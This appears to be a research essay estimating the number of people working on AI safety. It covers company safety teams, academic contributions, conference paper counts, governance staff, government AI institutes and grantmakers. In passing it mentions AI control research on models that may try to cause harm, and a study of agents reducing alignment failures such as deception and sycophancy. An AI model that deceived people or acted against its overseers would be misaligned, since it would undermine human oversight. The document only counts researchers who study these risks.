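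DeepMind has not updated its 2024 headcount range, and neither of its safety team's two July 2026 posts gives a headcount. In the second, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say that the team focuses on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of DeepMind does. This helps clarify the team's scope, since it implies that people elsewhere in the company work on less severe or more immediate harms.

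Counting only the members of DeepMind's AGI safety team would miss the growth of frontier safety work elsewhere at Google. Frontier safety is DeepMind's name for assessing whether its most advanced models could cause severe harm, and for preparing defences. The AGI safety team did much of this work itself in August 2024, but Shah and Farquhar write in the first July 2026 post that the work had since expanded and spread across "a huge number of teams" at Google. Some of those teams may be outside DeepMind, in which case Olson's four-company count would leave their staff out of both the safety total and the 11,000 employees.

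Kokotajlo's figures for OpenAI are rougher, but other evidence supports them. Shah thought OpenAI's safety team had probably been about as large as DeepMind's before people started to leave, and Kokotajlo's figure of 30 is near the middle of the 22 to 36 people DeepMind had at the end of 2023. Goldman also names ten people who left, including the two heads of a safety team, and these departures account for most of the drop from 30 to 16. Kokotajlo had been gone for four months by August, though he still had friends working on AGI safety at the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, but the quoted statement doesn't include an alternative headcount.

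McAleese's estimate of 15 for OpenAI a year later is almost the same as Kokotajlo's 16. OpenAI may have hired or lost safety researchers between the two estimates, but 15 is at least a reasonable number for people focused on the long-term dangers of AGI, the only group Kokotajlo was trying to count. Goldman notes that other OpenAI employees worked on the safety of current models.

There is no inside figure of this kind for Anthropic. Shah's comparison was a guess about a competitor, made while comparing each company's safety papers per person in 2023 and 2024. McAleese also ranks Anthropic above DeepMind, but the estimate of 40 people is probably too low if DeepMind had 30 to 50 in 2024 and Anthropic's team was "substantially larger". About 70 former Anthropic fellows now work there full-time on safety, which also suggests that 40 is too low. McAleese's table classes all 40 people under interpretability.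 This may only be because each organisation gets one category, but it could mean the estimate gave too little weight to Anthropic's other safety teams.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Some of the rise from 85 to about 370 must come from hiring, since these companies were growing fast. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research and engineering staff had been growing by roughly 97% a year, or about 40% in six months. If its safety staff grew at the same rate, it went from 15 people to 21 in six months. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, or growing by 73% every six months. DeepMind's 39% growth in 2023 is equivalent to 18% in six months.

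A second part of the rise may be people McAleese missed but should have counted under the 2025 rules. Correcting generously for this would put DeepMind at 50 people in September 2025, the top of its own range for 2024, and Anthropic at 70. The last column below is Olson's total without xAI, divided among the companies using Mentat's figure for OpenAI.

| Company | September 2025 | With six months' growth | With growth and corrections | March 2026 |
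|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 21 | 21 | About 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 70 | 105 | 180 | About 170 |
| **Total** | **85** | **126** | **201** | **About 370** |

Growth explains 41 of the 285 additional people (14%), and growth and corrections together explain 116 (41%). The remaining 59% to 86% of the gap is due to differences in definition and any mistakes in Olson's count. The 59% figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats a 2026 count of former fellows at Anthropic as a 2025 number, then adds another six months of growth.

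The two counts may be consistent for Anthropic and DeepMind. With generous assumptions, McAleese's 70 people there become 180, slightly more than Olson's total without OpenAI. At OpenAI, however, the staff would have had to double almost four times in six months to grow from 15 to 200, which is not plausible.

The two OpenAI figures almost certainly describe different groups, so both could be accurate. The 15 are roughly the people Kokotajlo had in mind, who worry about future systems that humans might not be able to control. The 200 probably include people who test current models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, or protect users in distress. As an estimate of how many people at OpenAI work on controlling future AI, 200 is probably far too high.

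This conclusion depends on Mentat's figure of 200 coming from Olson's count. If it came from elsewhere and Olson counted only 100 people at OpenAI, that would leave about 270 at Anthropic and DeepMind, and definitions would matter a lot there too. The overall share of 59% to 86% would stay the same, because it is calculated only from the totals.

The choice of definition matters little for xAI, since two or three people is a tiny team on almost any definition. McAleese didn't list xAI in 2025, and including it would have changed the technical total by less than 1%. Mentat's complaint that a combined percentage "flatters the laggards" is fair, because an average across four companies describes none of them well when one has 200 people and another has two or three.

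### How OpenAI's Superalignment team disappeared from the count

OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, so a count of safety staff by team would have shown its headcount falling to zero.

But Kokotajlo still counted about 16 people working on AGI safety three months later. Some members of the old team had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. A headcount based on team names, rather than on what each person worked on, would have missed them.

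The resignations are different, because those people did leave OpenAI. But the field may have lost fewer than the 14 people OpenAI lost, since some of them may have taken safety jobs elsewhere. If someone updating a table of organisations changes only the new employer's row, the person who moved is counted twice and the field appears to have grown by one.

More than the labels changed at OpenAI. Leike said when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were becoming more marginal, and that the company had discouraged attempts to publish research on AGI risks. If they are right, some of the 16 were probably less able to do useful work than before, which a headcount would not show. They may also have published less, in which case a count based on papers would have fallen faster than the number of staff.

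Departures are harder to see in the headcount of a large team than in that of a small one. Tech Brew counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, some of whom had safety roles. Losing one person out of 200 changes a count by half a percent, much less than the error in any of these estimates. xAI has two or three safety staff, so losing one would shrink the team by a third or a half.

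### The safety teams due by 31 December 2026

Six companies have promised to set up internal safety teams by the end of 2026, though this may not produce official headcounts. The promise came out of a September agreement with President Trump that focused on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

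The agreement had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has now committed to:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

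These commitments are all voluntary, and none requires a company to publish how many people are on its team. A company with a large team would have good reason to publish the number anyway, perhaps in its roadmap. But if only those companies do, the published figures will overstate the average team size.

The commitments as Stan lists them also set no minimum size for the team and don't require its members to be new hires. A company could meet the deadline by moving 20 people out of its existing safety teams, which would leave its total safety staff unchanged. Adding those 20 to an older estimate for that company would count them twice.

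The size of a monitoring team also would not be a substitute for the existing estimates, because monitoring whether models are safe is only one part of safety work. A researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks might never join such a team. The six companies also include Nvidia, which mainly makes chips and appears in neither McAleese's table nor Olson's count. To be comparable with either, a published number would need a date, the share of time that people spend on safety, and a breakdown by type of work, so that readers could separate alignment research from account bans.

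## University researchers and published papers

Staff lists often miss academics who work on AI safety, because these researchers may split their time between safety and other research, call the work something else, and belong to a computer science department rather than a safety organisation. A professor might supervise two students on interpretability and six on medical imaging, and teach for half the year. Someone compiling a table of organisations could count that group as eight people, two, or none.

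Universities account for 136 of the 604 technical staff in McAleese's 2025 table. The table lists 10 people at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, but one CHAI researcher put the real figure at 18, excluding people on the centre's website who don't work on safety. If every university row were too low by the same proportion, the university total would rise to 245, but one disputed row is weak evidence that the others are also too low.

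The same researcher was right that the table leaves out Chinese groups. The technical list has one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 people. Tsinghua University isn't on it, although it ranks fifth in the world for the number of articles related to AI safety, according to *Still a drop in the bucket* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford are the top three. McAleese's table has only 8 people at Carnegie Mellon, all in Vincent Conitzer's group.

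Stanford's count depends heavily on which research is labelled AI safety. The Stanford Center for AI Safety dates from 2018, but McAleese left it out in 2022, then listed it with 20 people in 2025, more than any other university group. Gavin Leech cited it in 2020 as an example of relevant research outside the AI safety community, because it worked on many of the right topics without mentioning alignment or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

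### Leech's estimate of relevant academic work

Leech avoided lists of organisations altogether in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). The estimate starts from everyone in academic computer science who works on AI, roughly 84,000 to 103,000 people, and multiplies that number by the share of their work that is relevant to controlling AGI:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the safety-relevant share of all academic AI work.
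- C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the share that aims to make current systems safe.
- CS is the part of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

Research on robustness fits the CS term, because a system that breaks when its input is slightly noisy is both less safe and less useful. SL depends on what Leech calls the mid-term safety hypothesis, that some work on current systems will apply to AGI. If that is false, SL and the whole estimate are close to zero, however many academics there are.

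Leech put guesses for the four percentages in an online model, invited readers to change them, and warned that the average results were "not to be trusted". An example shows why. It uses a field of 93,500 people, the middle of Leech's range, and invented starting percentages of 90% for C, 5% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL.

| Change to the starting guesses | Relevant share | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 888 |
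| CS is 1% | 0.59% | 552 |
| CS is 10% | 1.40% | 1,309 |
| SL is 5% | 0.48% | 444 |
| SL is 20% | 1.90% | 1,777 |
| S, CS and SL all halved | 0.24% | 222 |
| S, CS and SL all doubled | 3.80% | 3,553 |

Nobody could say with confidence whether 5% or 10% of capabilities research also helps with short-term safety. If three such guesses are all off by a factor of two in the same direction, the answer moves up or down by a factor of four, so the last two rows differ by a factor of 16.

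Hilton's adaptation of Leech's method has a similarly wide interval, from 125 to 1,848 technical FTE. Its mean of 580 includes people at safety organisations. The other two inputs to Hilton's estimate of 400 were estimates of that group alone, 196 and 267, so wider academia probably accounted for 310 to 380 of the 580, less than half a percent of Leech's pool.

Each additional tenth of a percentage point in the relevant share adds about 90 people, and a share of about 1.7% would be enough to reach the upper limit. The lower limit of 125 is below both of the other inputs. The total could be that low only if academia added almost nothing and the organisations were smaller than Hilton thought.

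It is also doubtful that the result is a headcount. In the invented example, 888 FTE could equally mean 888 academics who work only on AI safety, or 93,500 academics who have never thought about AI safety but whose research is each about 1% relevant to it. Leech wanted to know how much useful work gets done, and for that purpose the two cases are similar. But the number of people working full-time on AI safety is 888 in the first case and zero in the second.

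### How much to discount academic work

Leech then assumed that a unit of this adjacent work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at AGI, which would make the 888 FTE equivalent to 178 dedicated researchers. Because the 178 is adjusted for usefulness, it shouldn't be added to a headcount.

Leech meant the model to be conservative. It leaves out industry, every academic field except computer science, and the benefits of having senior academics who can train students and influence policy. To avoid double counting, it also leaves out university centres that already belonged to the AI safety community, such as CHAI. Leech thought perhaps a third of the community's work took place at universities, so the model doesn't give a total for universities.

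Several readers thought that 80% was too small a discount. One of them, Buck, argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working on a different problem will rarely help with its core difficulties. Buck guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the valuable work. Leech found about 110 dedicated researchers in a review of the field's 2019 output. With that number and the 888 academics in the example, the discount would have to be about 95% to match Buck's guess. At 80%, the academics would be doing about 60% of the valuable work.

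Another reader, Vojta, asked how much less useful research is when its author doesn't know about the risk it might reduce. Vojta could imagine a loss of 10% or 98%, which would leave either 90% or 2% of the useful work, a 45-fold difference.

As a check, Leech looked for academic work with implications for alignment and found nine examples from about two decades. Buck pointed out that Leech rated two pieces of the dedicated community's work from 2019 alone as more significant than any of the nine. That seems to count against academia's productivity, though Leech replied that the nine were just examples that had come to mind.

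Benjamin Todd accepted the main argument but noted that it applies to most problems. Another reader said that animal welfare would also look less neglected if every academic who studies animals counted towards it. Leech later summed up the post by saying that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That is about right, because relevant work did exist outside the organisations, but this method couldn't measure it to within a factor of ten.

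### Safety papers at three conferences

Published papers give a firmer starting point, because conferences list every paper they accept. In July 2026 a team posted on the EA Forum a classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; and truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to it.

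The model classified 2,328 papers as AI safety, or 4.2% of the total. The last column of the table comes from a separate classification in *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers more conferences, including three on AI ethics.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share | Share in *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
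| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% | – |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% | – |

The two sets of shares are close, so the rise is unlikely to result from one team's instructions to a model. In both, the number of safety papers grew by a factor of more than 3.5 between 2023 and 2024. Nobody can train that many new researchers in a year, so most of the additional authors were probably already working in machine learning and either changed topic or began to describe their topic as safety.

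The team also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 (56%) and for 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve (16%). Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the 2026 share is also lower than the share for 2019 to 2025 combined, which was about a third. Across all the years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link.

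So the kinds of organisations McAleese lists publish more than they used to, but most of the growth comes from elsewhere. That supports the CHAI researcher's view that McAleese's count misses more people than it wrongly includes. However, some of the 804 papers without a link in 2026 come from ordinary technology companies rather than universities. Some university papers have a link because the team counted funding as well as employment. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers.

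Which organisation a paper counts towards also depends on the rules for assigning credit. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 safety papers but, under the team's rules, led only 42. MATS, the training programme, came top with 48, partly because the team credited it even when it appeared only in the acknowledgements.

The team lists several limits. It estimates that it missed about 10% of the links to organisations, but including them would raise the 2026 share only from 16% to about 17%. Judging papers by title and abstract is less reliable, because there is no clear boundary between safety and neighbouring topics such as explainability. The team also didn't score how relevant each paper was to existential risk, because it found that language models did this badly. A paper on a narrow way of attacking chatbots therefore counts as much as one on detecting deception.

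The most serious limit is that much safety research never goes to these conferences and appears instead in workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. The team therefore says its data shows how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not how big the field is. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. McAleese's table lists 10 people at Redwood Research under AI control.

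### From papers to people

Estimating headcount from the number of papers requires knowing how many authors each paper has, how often the same person appears on several papers, and how much of their time each person spends on safety.

Preprints in the main AI category on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, averaged about 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025, according to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026). If safety papers followed the same trend, the number of author names would have risen by a quarter even with no increase in papers. Famous papers have longer author lists. *What holds AI safety together?* analyzed 200 safety papers picked by hand as the field's canon and found 1,815 different authors, or about 9 per paper. The total from those 200 papers alone is three times McAleese's technical headcount.

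Repeat authors are harder to deal with, but they follow a fairly regular pattern known as Lotka's law:

Y = C ÷ Xⁿ

Here Y is the number of people who have written X papers, C is the number who have written exactly one, and n is usually about 2. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese fitted the law to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum and got C = 80 and n = 2.3. The number of people who posted twice is then 80 ÷ 2^2.3, or about 16. Stopping at ten posts, the formula gives:

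| Posts in six months | People | Posts written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 6 | 19 |
| 4 to 10 | 9 | 51 |
| **Total** | **112** | **183** |

(The rows don't quite add up because of rounding.) The 112 people wrote an average of 1.6 posts each, or 183 in total. But 72% of them posted only once, while the 14% who posted three or more times wrote 38% of the posts. Counting everyone who posted gives 112 researchers, but requiring at least three posts gives about 16.

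Conference authors are even more likely to appear only once. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted distinct authors at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers for 216 keywords from AI safety and AI ethics, then used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword by accident. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people, 78% of whom had only one paper in the set. That share would correspond to an exponent of about 2.7 in Lotka's formula.

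Roytburg and Miller classed 9,634 of the authors as purely safety, meaning their papers matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords. Only 1,233 of them had written two or more papers. The other 8,401 include new PhD students who will stay in the field and engineers who helped with one experiment and went back to other work.

The count of 1,233 leaves out some committed safety researchers, though, because it excludes people whose papers had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords. About half of all the repeat authors were in this mixed group, which would include a safety researcher who once wrote about fairness. People who write more papers are more likely to fall into it, so the keyword rule tends to remove the most productive researchers. Including the whole group gives about 3,560, which is too high because it adds people who mainly work on ethics.

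Both numbers also cover six years, so they include people who have since left. They exclude all preprints, as well as 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS, which were not yet in the conference databases. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly to avoid counting papers twice, since authors often post a paper online and also submit it to a conference. This excludes researchers who publish only online, as many at safety organisations do.

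These figures allow a rough estimate of how much research time stood behind the 744 safety papers accepted at the three main conferences in 2025:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Author names | 5.5 per paper | 4,092 |
| Different people | 1.64 papers each, from the forum fit | About 2,500 |
| People outside the tracked organisations | 84%, the share of papers without a link in 2026 | About 2,100 |
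| FTE | 25% of each person's time | About 525 |

The estimate of 2,500 different people works out to 3.4 per paper, close to the 3.2 that Roytburg and Miller found, so the early steps look reasonable. The time share in the last row is a guess, and the result ranges from 210 FTE at 10% to 1,050 at 50%. An average of 10% to 25% seems more likely than 50%, because most of these people wrote one safety paper that year, often alongside papers on other subjects.

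That would add about 200 to 500 FTE to McAleese's technical total of 604. The true figure could be higher, because *Whose Safety?* covered more conferences and found 1,282 safety papers in 2025. It could also be lower under a strict definition, since many of the papers have little to do with existential risk. Even so, it is now hard to choose assumptions that make the missing group negligible, though this was still possible with Leech's model in 2020.

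The same method gives a much smaller estimate for 2022, fewer than 150 different authors, when the three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers. That is less than half the 310 to 380 FTE that Hilton's adaptation seems to have assigned to the wider academic world at about that time. Some of the difference is work that appeared elsewhere. The rest is probably research on subjects such as reliability and explainability, which Leech considered partly relevant but the conference data classifies separately.

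### Why output and headcount can separate

McAleese used Lotka's law in 2022 to argue that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. McAleese held the exponent n fixed and doubled only the constant C, which doubles the number of people at every level of productivity and therefore the number of posts. McAleese expected that if the number of researchers grew fivefold by 2030, the number of papers would too. The proportional growth follows from the formula, not from data about how research fields grow. A field that doubles by recruiting beginners might gain many authors with one paper and few with ten.

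Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's technical headcount grew by a factor of 2.2, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew by a factor of 15.5. The headcount would have reached about 4,300 if it had grown as fast as the number of papers. Part of the gap is due to growth in the conferences themselves, which accepted about two and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Safety's share of those papers also rose about sixfold, and much of that rise came from authors whom McAleese's table was not designed to include. People who were already doing safety research may also have begun to submit more of it to conferences.

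AI agents could widen the gap further, because they now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to come up with one. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

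Public benchmarks already measure these failures, which makes them easier for an agent to work on than a poorly defined problem. But many conference papers are about problems that benchmarks already measure. If five people with agents can write as many papers as ten people used to, a headcount estimate that assumes the old number of papers per person will be ten instead of five.

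## Governance and policy staff

Many people who work on AI governance work for organisations that also do other things. A policy analyst at a think tank may split their time between facial recognition and rules for the most powerful AI models. Technical researchers usually publish papers on recognisable topics such as interpretability, but much policy work ends up in private memos and meetings.

Civil servants are especially hard to classify. According to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*, one senior British government post involves leading a team of 500 and overseeing the UK AI Security Institute, AI regulation, online safety and the government's plan for using AI. McAleese's worldwide governance total for 2025 is also 500, so counting the whole team would roughly double that total. Counting only the institute would leave out the officials who draft AI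 regulation, some of whom presumably think about catastrophic risks.

Campaign groups raise a different problem because many rely on volunteers. A hundred volunteers who each work four hours a week make 10 FTE. McAleese's 2025 table lists Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, at 20 FTE but doesn't show how many of those are volunteers.

### The 2022 table: 86 people or 55?

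McAleese's governance table in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* has 12 named organisations and a row for everyone else.

| Non-technical research, 2022 | Estimate | Bounds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 10 | 5–40 | Medium |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 10 | 5–15 | High |
| OpenAI | 10 | 1–20 | Low |
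| DeepMind | 10 | 1–20 | Low |
| Other | 10 | 5–30 | Low |
| Rethink Priorities | 8 | 5–10 | High |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5 | 5–10 | High |
| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 2–15 | Medium |
| Epoch AI | 4 | 2–10 | High |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 3–10 | Medium |
| Future of Life Institute | 4 | 3–6 | Medium |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 3 | 2–7 | Medium |
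| AI Impacts | 3 | 2–10 | High |
| **Total** | **86** | **41–203** | Medium |

The estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind make up almost a quarter of the total but are based on very little evidence. Both started at 5. McAleese raised OpenAI's to 10 after a reader commented that it had more than 5 people in such roles, without giving an exact number. McAleese also raised DeepMind's to 10 but gave no reason.

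The longest argument was about CSET. Mauricio, the commenter who put the overall total at about 55, said that CSET wasn't focused on AI safety and that perhaps a few of its researchers should count. McAleese kept the CSET estimate at 10, partly because CSET had already produced more than 20 publications that year, about half related to AI governance. Mauricio replied that they had it "on good word" that well under 10 people there focused on safety, but accepted that McAleese might not want to rely on a stranger online.

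The publications don't settle the question, because a report on AI governance might be about military procurement or the supply of engineers, whereas McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk. By that definition Mauricio was probably right, although the evidence was second-hand.

Readers also disagreed about very small organisations. One said AI Impacts had exactly 5 people in non-technical work. McAleese found 2 researchers and 2 support staff on its website, and left the estimate at 3. Mauricio had heard a figure of about 3 FTE for Epoch AI, while another reader thought it was at least 5. McAleese chose 4, and suggested counting each part-timer as half a person.

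Mauricio's 55 and McAleese's 86 are closer than they look, because Mauricio was correcting an early version of the table. The gap of 31 people breaks down as follows:

- 11 are at organisations whose size the two still disagreed about, probably CSET above all
- 10 come from the later increases for OpenAI and DeepMind
- 10 are in the "Other" row, which McAleese hadn't yet added

Mauricio later suggested 4 for the "Other" row. Adding those 4 and the 10 extra company staff to Mauricio's 55 gives 69, so the real disagreement was between 69 and 86. Both figures are well below the 151 that Hilton took from the AI Watch directory a few months later.

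### The 2025 table

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 45 organisations and 489 full-time equivalents (FTE) in its governance table. Seven of the organisations account for 200 FTE, and there is some question about which staff to count at nearly all seven.

| Organisation | FTE | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | 50 | Its work covers AI law in general |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 40 | Few doubts about the topic, but the row grew from 10 in 2022 |
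| UK AI Security Institute | 25 | Another 50 staff are in the technical table |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 | Much of its work is on ethics and the humanities |
| CSET | 20 | It also studies other technologies and security questions |
| Epoch AI | 20 | It makes forecasts, and another 5 staff are in the technical table |
| Pause AI | 20 | The row may include volunteers |

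The table lists 10 policy staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind, the same as in 2022, and has no rows for Anthropic, Meta or xAI. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre commented that they could see a case for including all of the leading AI companies or none, but not only some. The researcher thought OpenAI was missing too, though the table includes it. McAleese agreed to add more companies.

Another reader was surprised that the policy groups Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations were missing. McAleese had not heard of them and promised to add them. They may be three of the four unnamed organisations, with a combined 11 staff, that brought the published total to 500. If so, and if the fourth was Anthropic, its policy team could have at most 8 people, which would be very small for a company of its size.

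The Leverhulme researcher also thought the table overcounted broad institutes. They guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 FTE, or about 6, worked on governing transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Some of those 6 were in a programme that mainly tests and benchmarks AI systems and advises policymakers based on its results, so even 6 might be too high a count for a governance table.

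McAleese replied that the figures were already meant to count only the staff at each organisation who focused on AI safety, but that some of these guesses may have been too high. McAleese offered to lower the Leverhulme figure, which is still 25 in the published table.

The researcher expected the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, to have the same problem. The calculation below treats CSET, the AI Now Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI the same way. These five organisations have 80 FTE between them, so counting only a quarter removes 60. The government bodies are the European AI Office, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The advocacy groups are the eight that McAleese labels as such.

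| Rule | FTE removed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the table | 0 | 489 |
| Broad institutes at a quarter | 60 | 429 |
| No advocacy groups | 74 | 415 |
| No government bodies | 85 | 404 |
| No government bodies, broad institutes at a quarter | 145 | 344 |
| All three changes | 219 | 270 |

For someone interested in catastrophic risk, 429 is probably the best of these totals. It includes every kind of employer and excludes only people who seem to work on something else. Leaving out government bodies would be odd in a count of governance staff, but it makes sense when counting how many people independent organisations employ.

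The one-quarter estimate is uncertain because it comes from one person's guess about one institute. It probably also discounts some staff twice. The count of only 5 FTE for Stanford's institute suggests that McAleese had already left out most of its staff. If half of the staff at the five institutes belong in the count, the total is 449.

### Staff at government AI institutes

The best official information is for the UK AI Security Institute. The institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff and separate policy, operations and strategy teams, so McAleese's figure of 50 technical staff was probably too low.

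The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article from May, gives the institute's total as about 100 employees. That conflicts with the official figure unless the other teams are very small. The institute is better placed to know, and the newspaper may have used a rounded or older number. The web page is undated, but it names the same interim director as the article, so the two figures probably describe similar periods.

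Some of the 100 may have joined after McAleese's count, and "technical staff" could include engineers who build software for the researchers. Still, a correction of 50 people would go in the technical total, raising it from 604 to about 654. The governance figure of 25 is harder to check because the institute doesn't give the size of its policy team. If McAleese's 25 included operations staff, fewer than 25 worked on policy.

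Civil service records could help to separate the two groups. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) gives names and job titles for some of the institute's recruits, including a head of testing and a head of alignment. But it covers only people the government appointed under exceptions to its normal recruitment rules, and it omits names redacted for confidentiality, so it gives a minimum number of recruits for those six months. Adding up successive lists would soon overstate the current staff, because some appointments are temporary, such as the head of testing's, which was for 24 months.

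A reorganisation will make British records harder to compare over time. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the government had decided to replace the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent department, with one that also covers business and trade. Anyone counting AI policy staff by department would see hundreds of people move from one to the other, even if nobody had changed jobs.

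McAleese estimates that CAISI has 10 staff, but there is no official headcount to compare this with. The Star reports that CAISI is smaller than the British institute and will receive about $10 million in 2026. That would pay for 40 people if each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads and computing, or 20 people at $500,000. These costs are guesses, but they suggest that the actual number could be two to four times McAleese's estimate. McAleese counts all 10 as governance staff, but CAISI also tests AI models, so some of its staff probably belong in the technical table.

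The estimate for the European AI Office has the same problem on a larger scale. McAleese counts 50 FTE there, a tenth of the governance total, but doesn't explain whether they are the whole staff or part of it. The office promotes the use of AI in Europe and helps to enforce the European Union's AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models but also, for example, software for screening job applicants. An official staff total would therefore set only an upper limit on the number of safety staff. Halving McAleese's figure would lower the governance total to 464, and doubling it would raise the total to 539.

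The table leaves out most other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that 10 other countries have set up organisations like the British institute. The Star lists similar ones in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Australia opened its centre in 2026, after McAleese's count, and the table includes two Chinese bodies. It has no rows for the institutes in the other five countries, which would add 50 people if they had 10 safety staff each.

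Officials outside these institutes are even harder to find. The spring 2026 review of hiring lists roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles, and gives a guess of around 500 people finishing them each year. If a fifth of them went to work for legislators or ordinary government departments, about 100 people a year would take jobs that McAleese's table doesn't cover. Nobody seems to have published the actual share.

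### The "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar

The number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from about 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, but this is a poor guide to staff numbers. The tag shows that someone has a profile and wants to be associated with the topic, not how much time they spend on it or which part of it they study. A law professor who writes one article a year about AI in hospitals could use the tag, as could a full-time researcher on international AI treaties. People who have moved on to another subject may never remove it.

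The tag also misses many people who do governance work, because campaigners, lobbyists and civil servants rarely publish academic papers and so have little reason to create a Scholar profile. In 2022, McAleese found that about 8 of the 45 tagged researchers worked outside the organisations on the list. That left about 37, so the tag covered at most about half of the 76 people McAleese counted at named governance organisations.

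McAleese used those 8 people to set the "Other" row at 10. The 2025 table has no such row, and McAleese didn't report how many of the 300 worked at listed organisations. If the share outside those organisations was the same as in 2022, the table is missing about 53 tagged researchers. The true number is probably higher, because one reader of the 2025 count described a "gigantic literature" on AI governance in the social sciences, and most social scientists work at universities that the table leaves out.

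Adding the 300 to the 489 would count many people twice. A better use of the list would be to look up where each of the 300 works, which one person could probably do in a few days.

### Grantmakers

Grantmakers decide which AI safety projects receive money from foundations and donors. Most counts exclude grantmakers because they don't do research or policy work, and Hilton grouped them with the complementary roles. Julian Hazell, who heads AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation and used to make grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated in 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers.

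Hazell's range is wide for such a small group, but an insider's estimate is more believable for this group than for the whole field because a few foundations provide most of the money. The group matters more than its size suggests, since Hazell estimates that it distributes hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even if 60 people distributed only $200 million, that would be more than $3 million per person on average.

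McAleese's 2025 table may already include some grantmakers, because it lists 15 FTE at Open Philanthropy under research. If all 15 are grantmakers, another 15 to 45 are missing. Some grantmakers fund technical work, so they may not belong in a governance total. The number of grantmakers is also changing quickly. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period.
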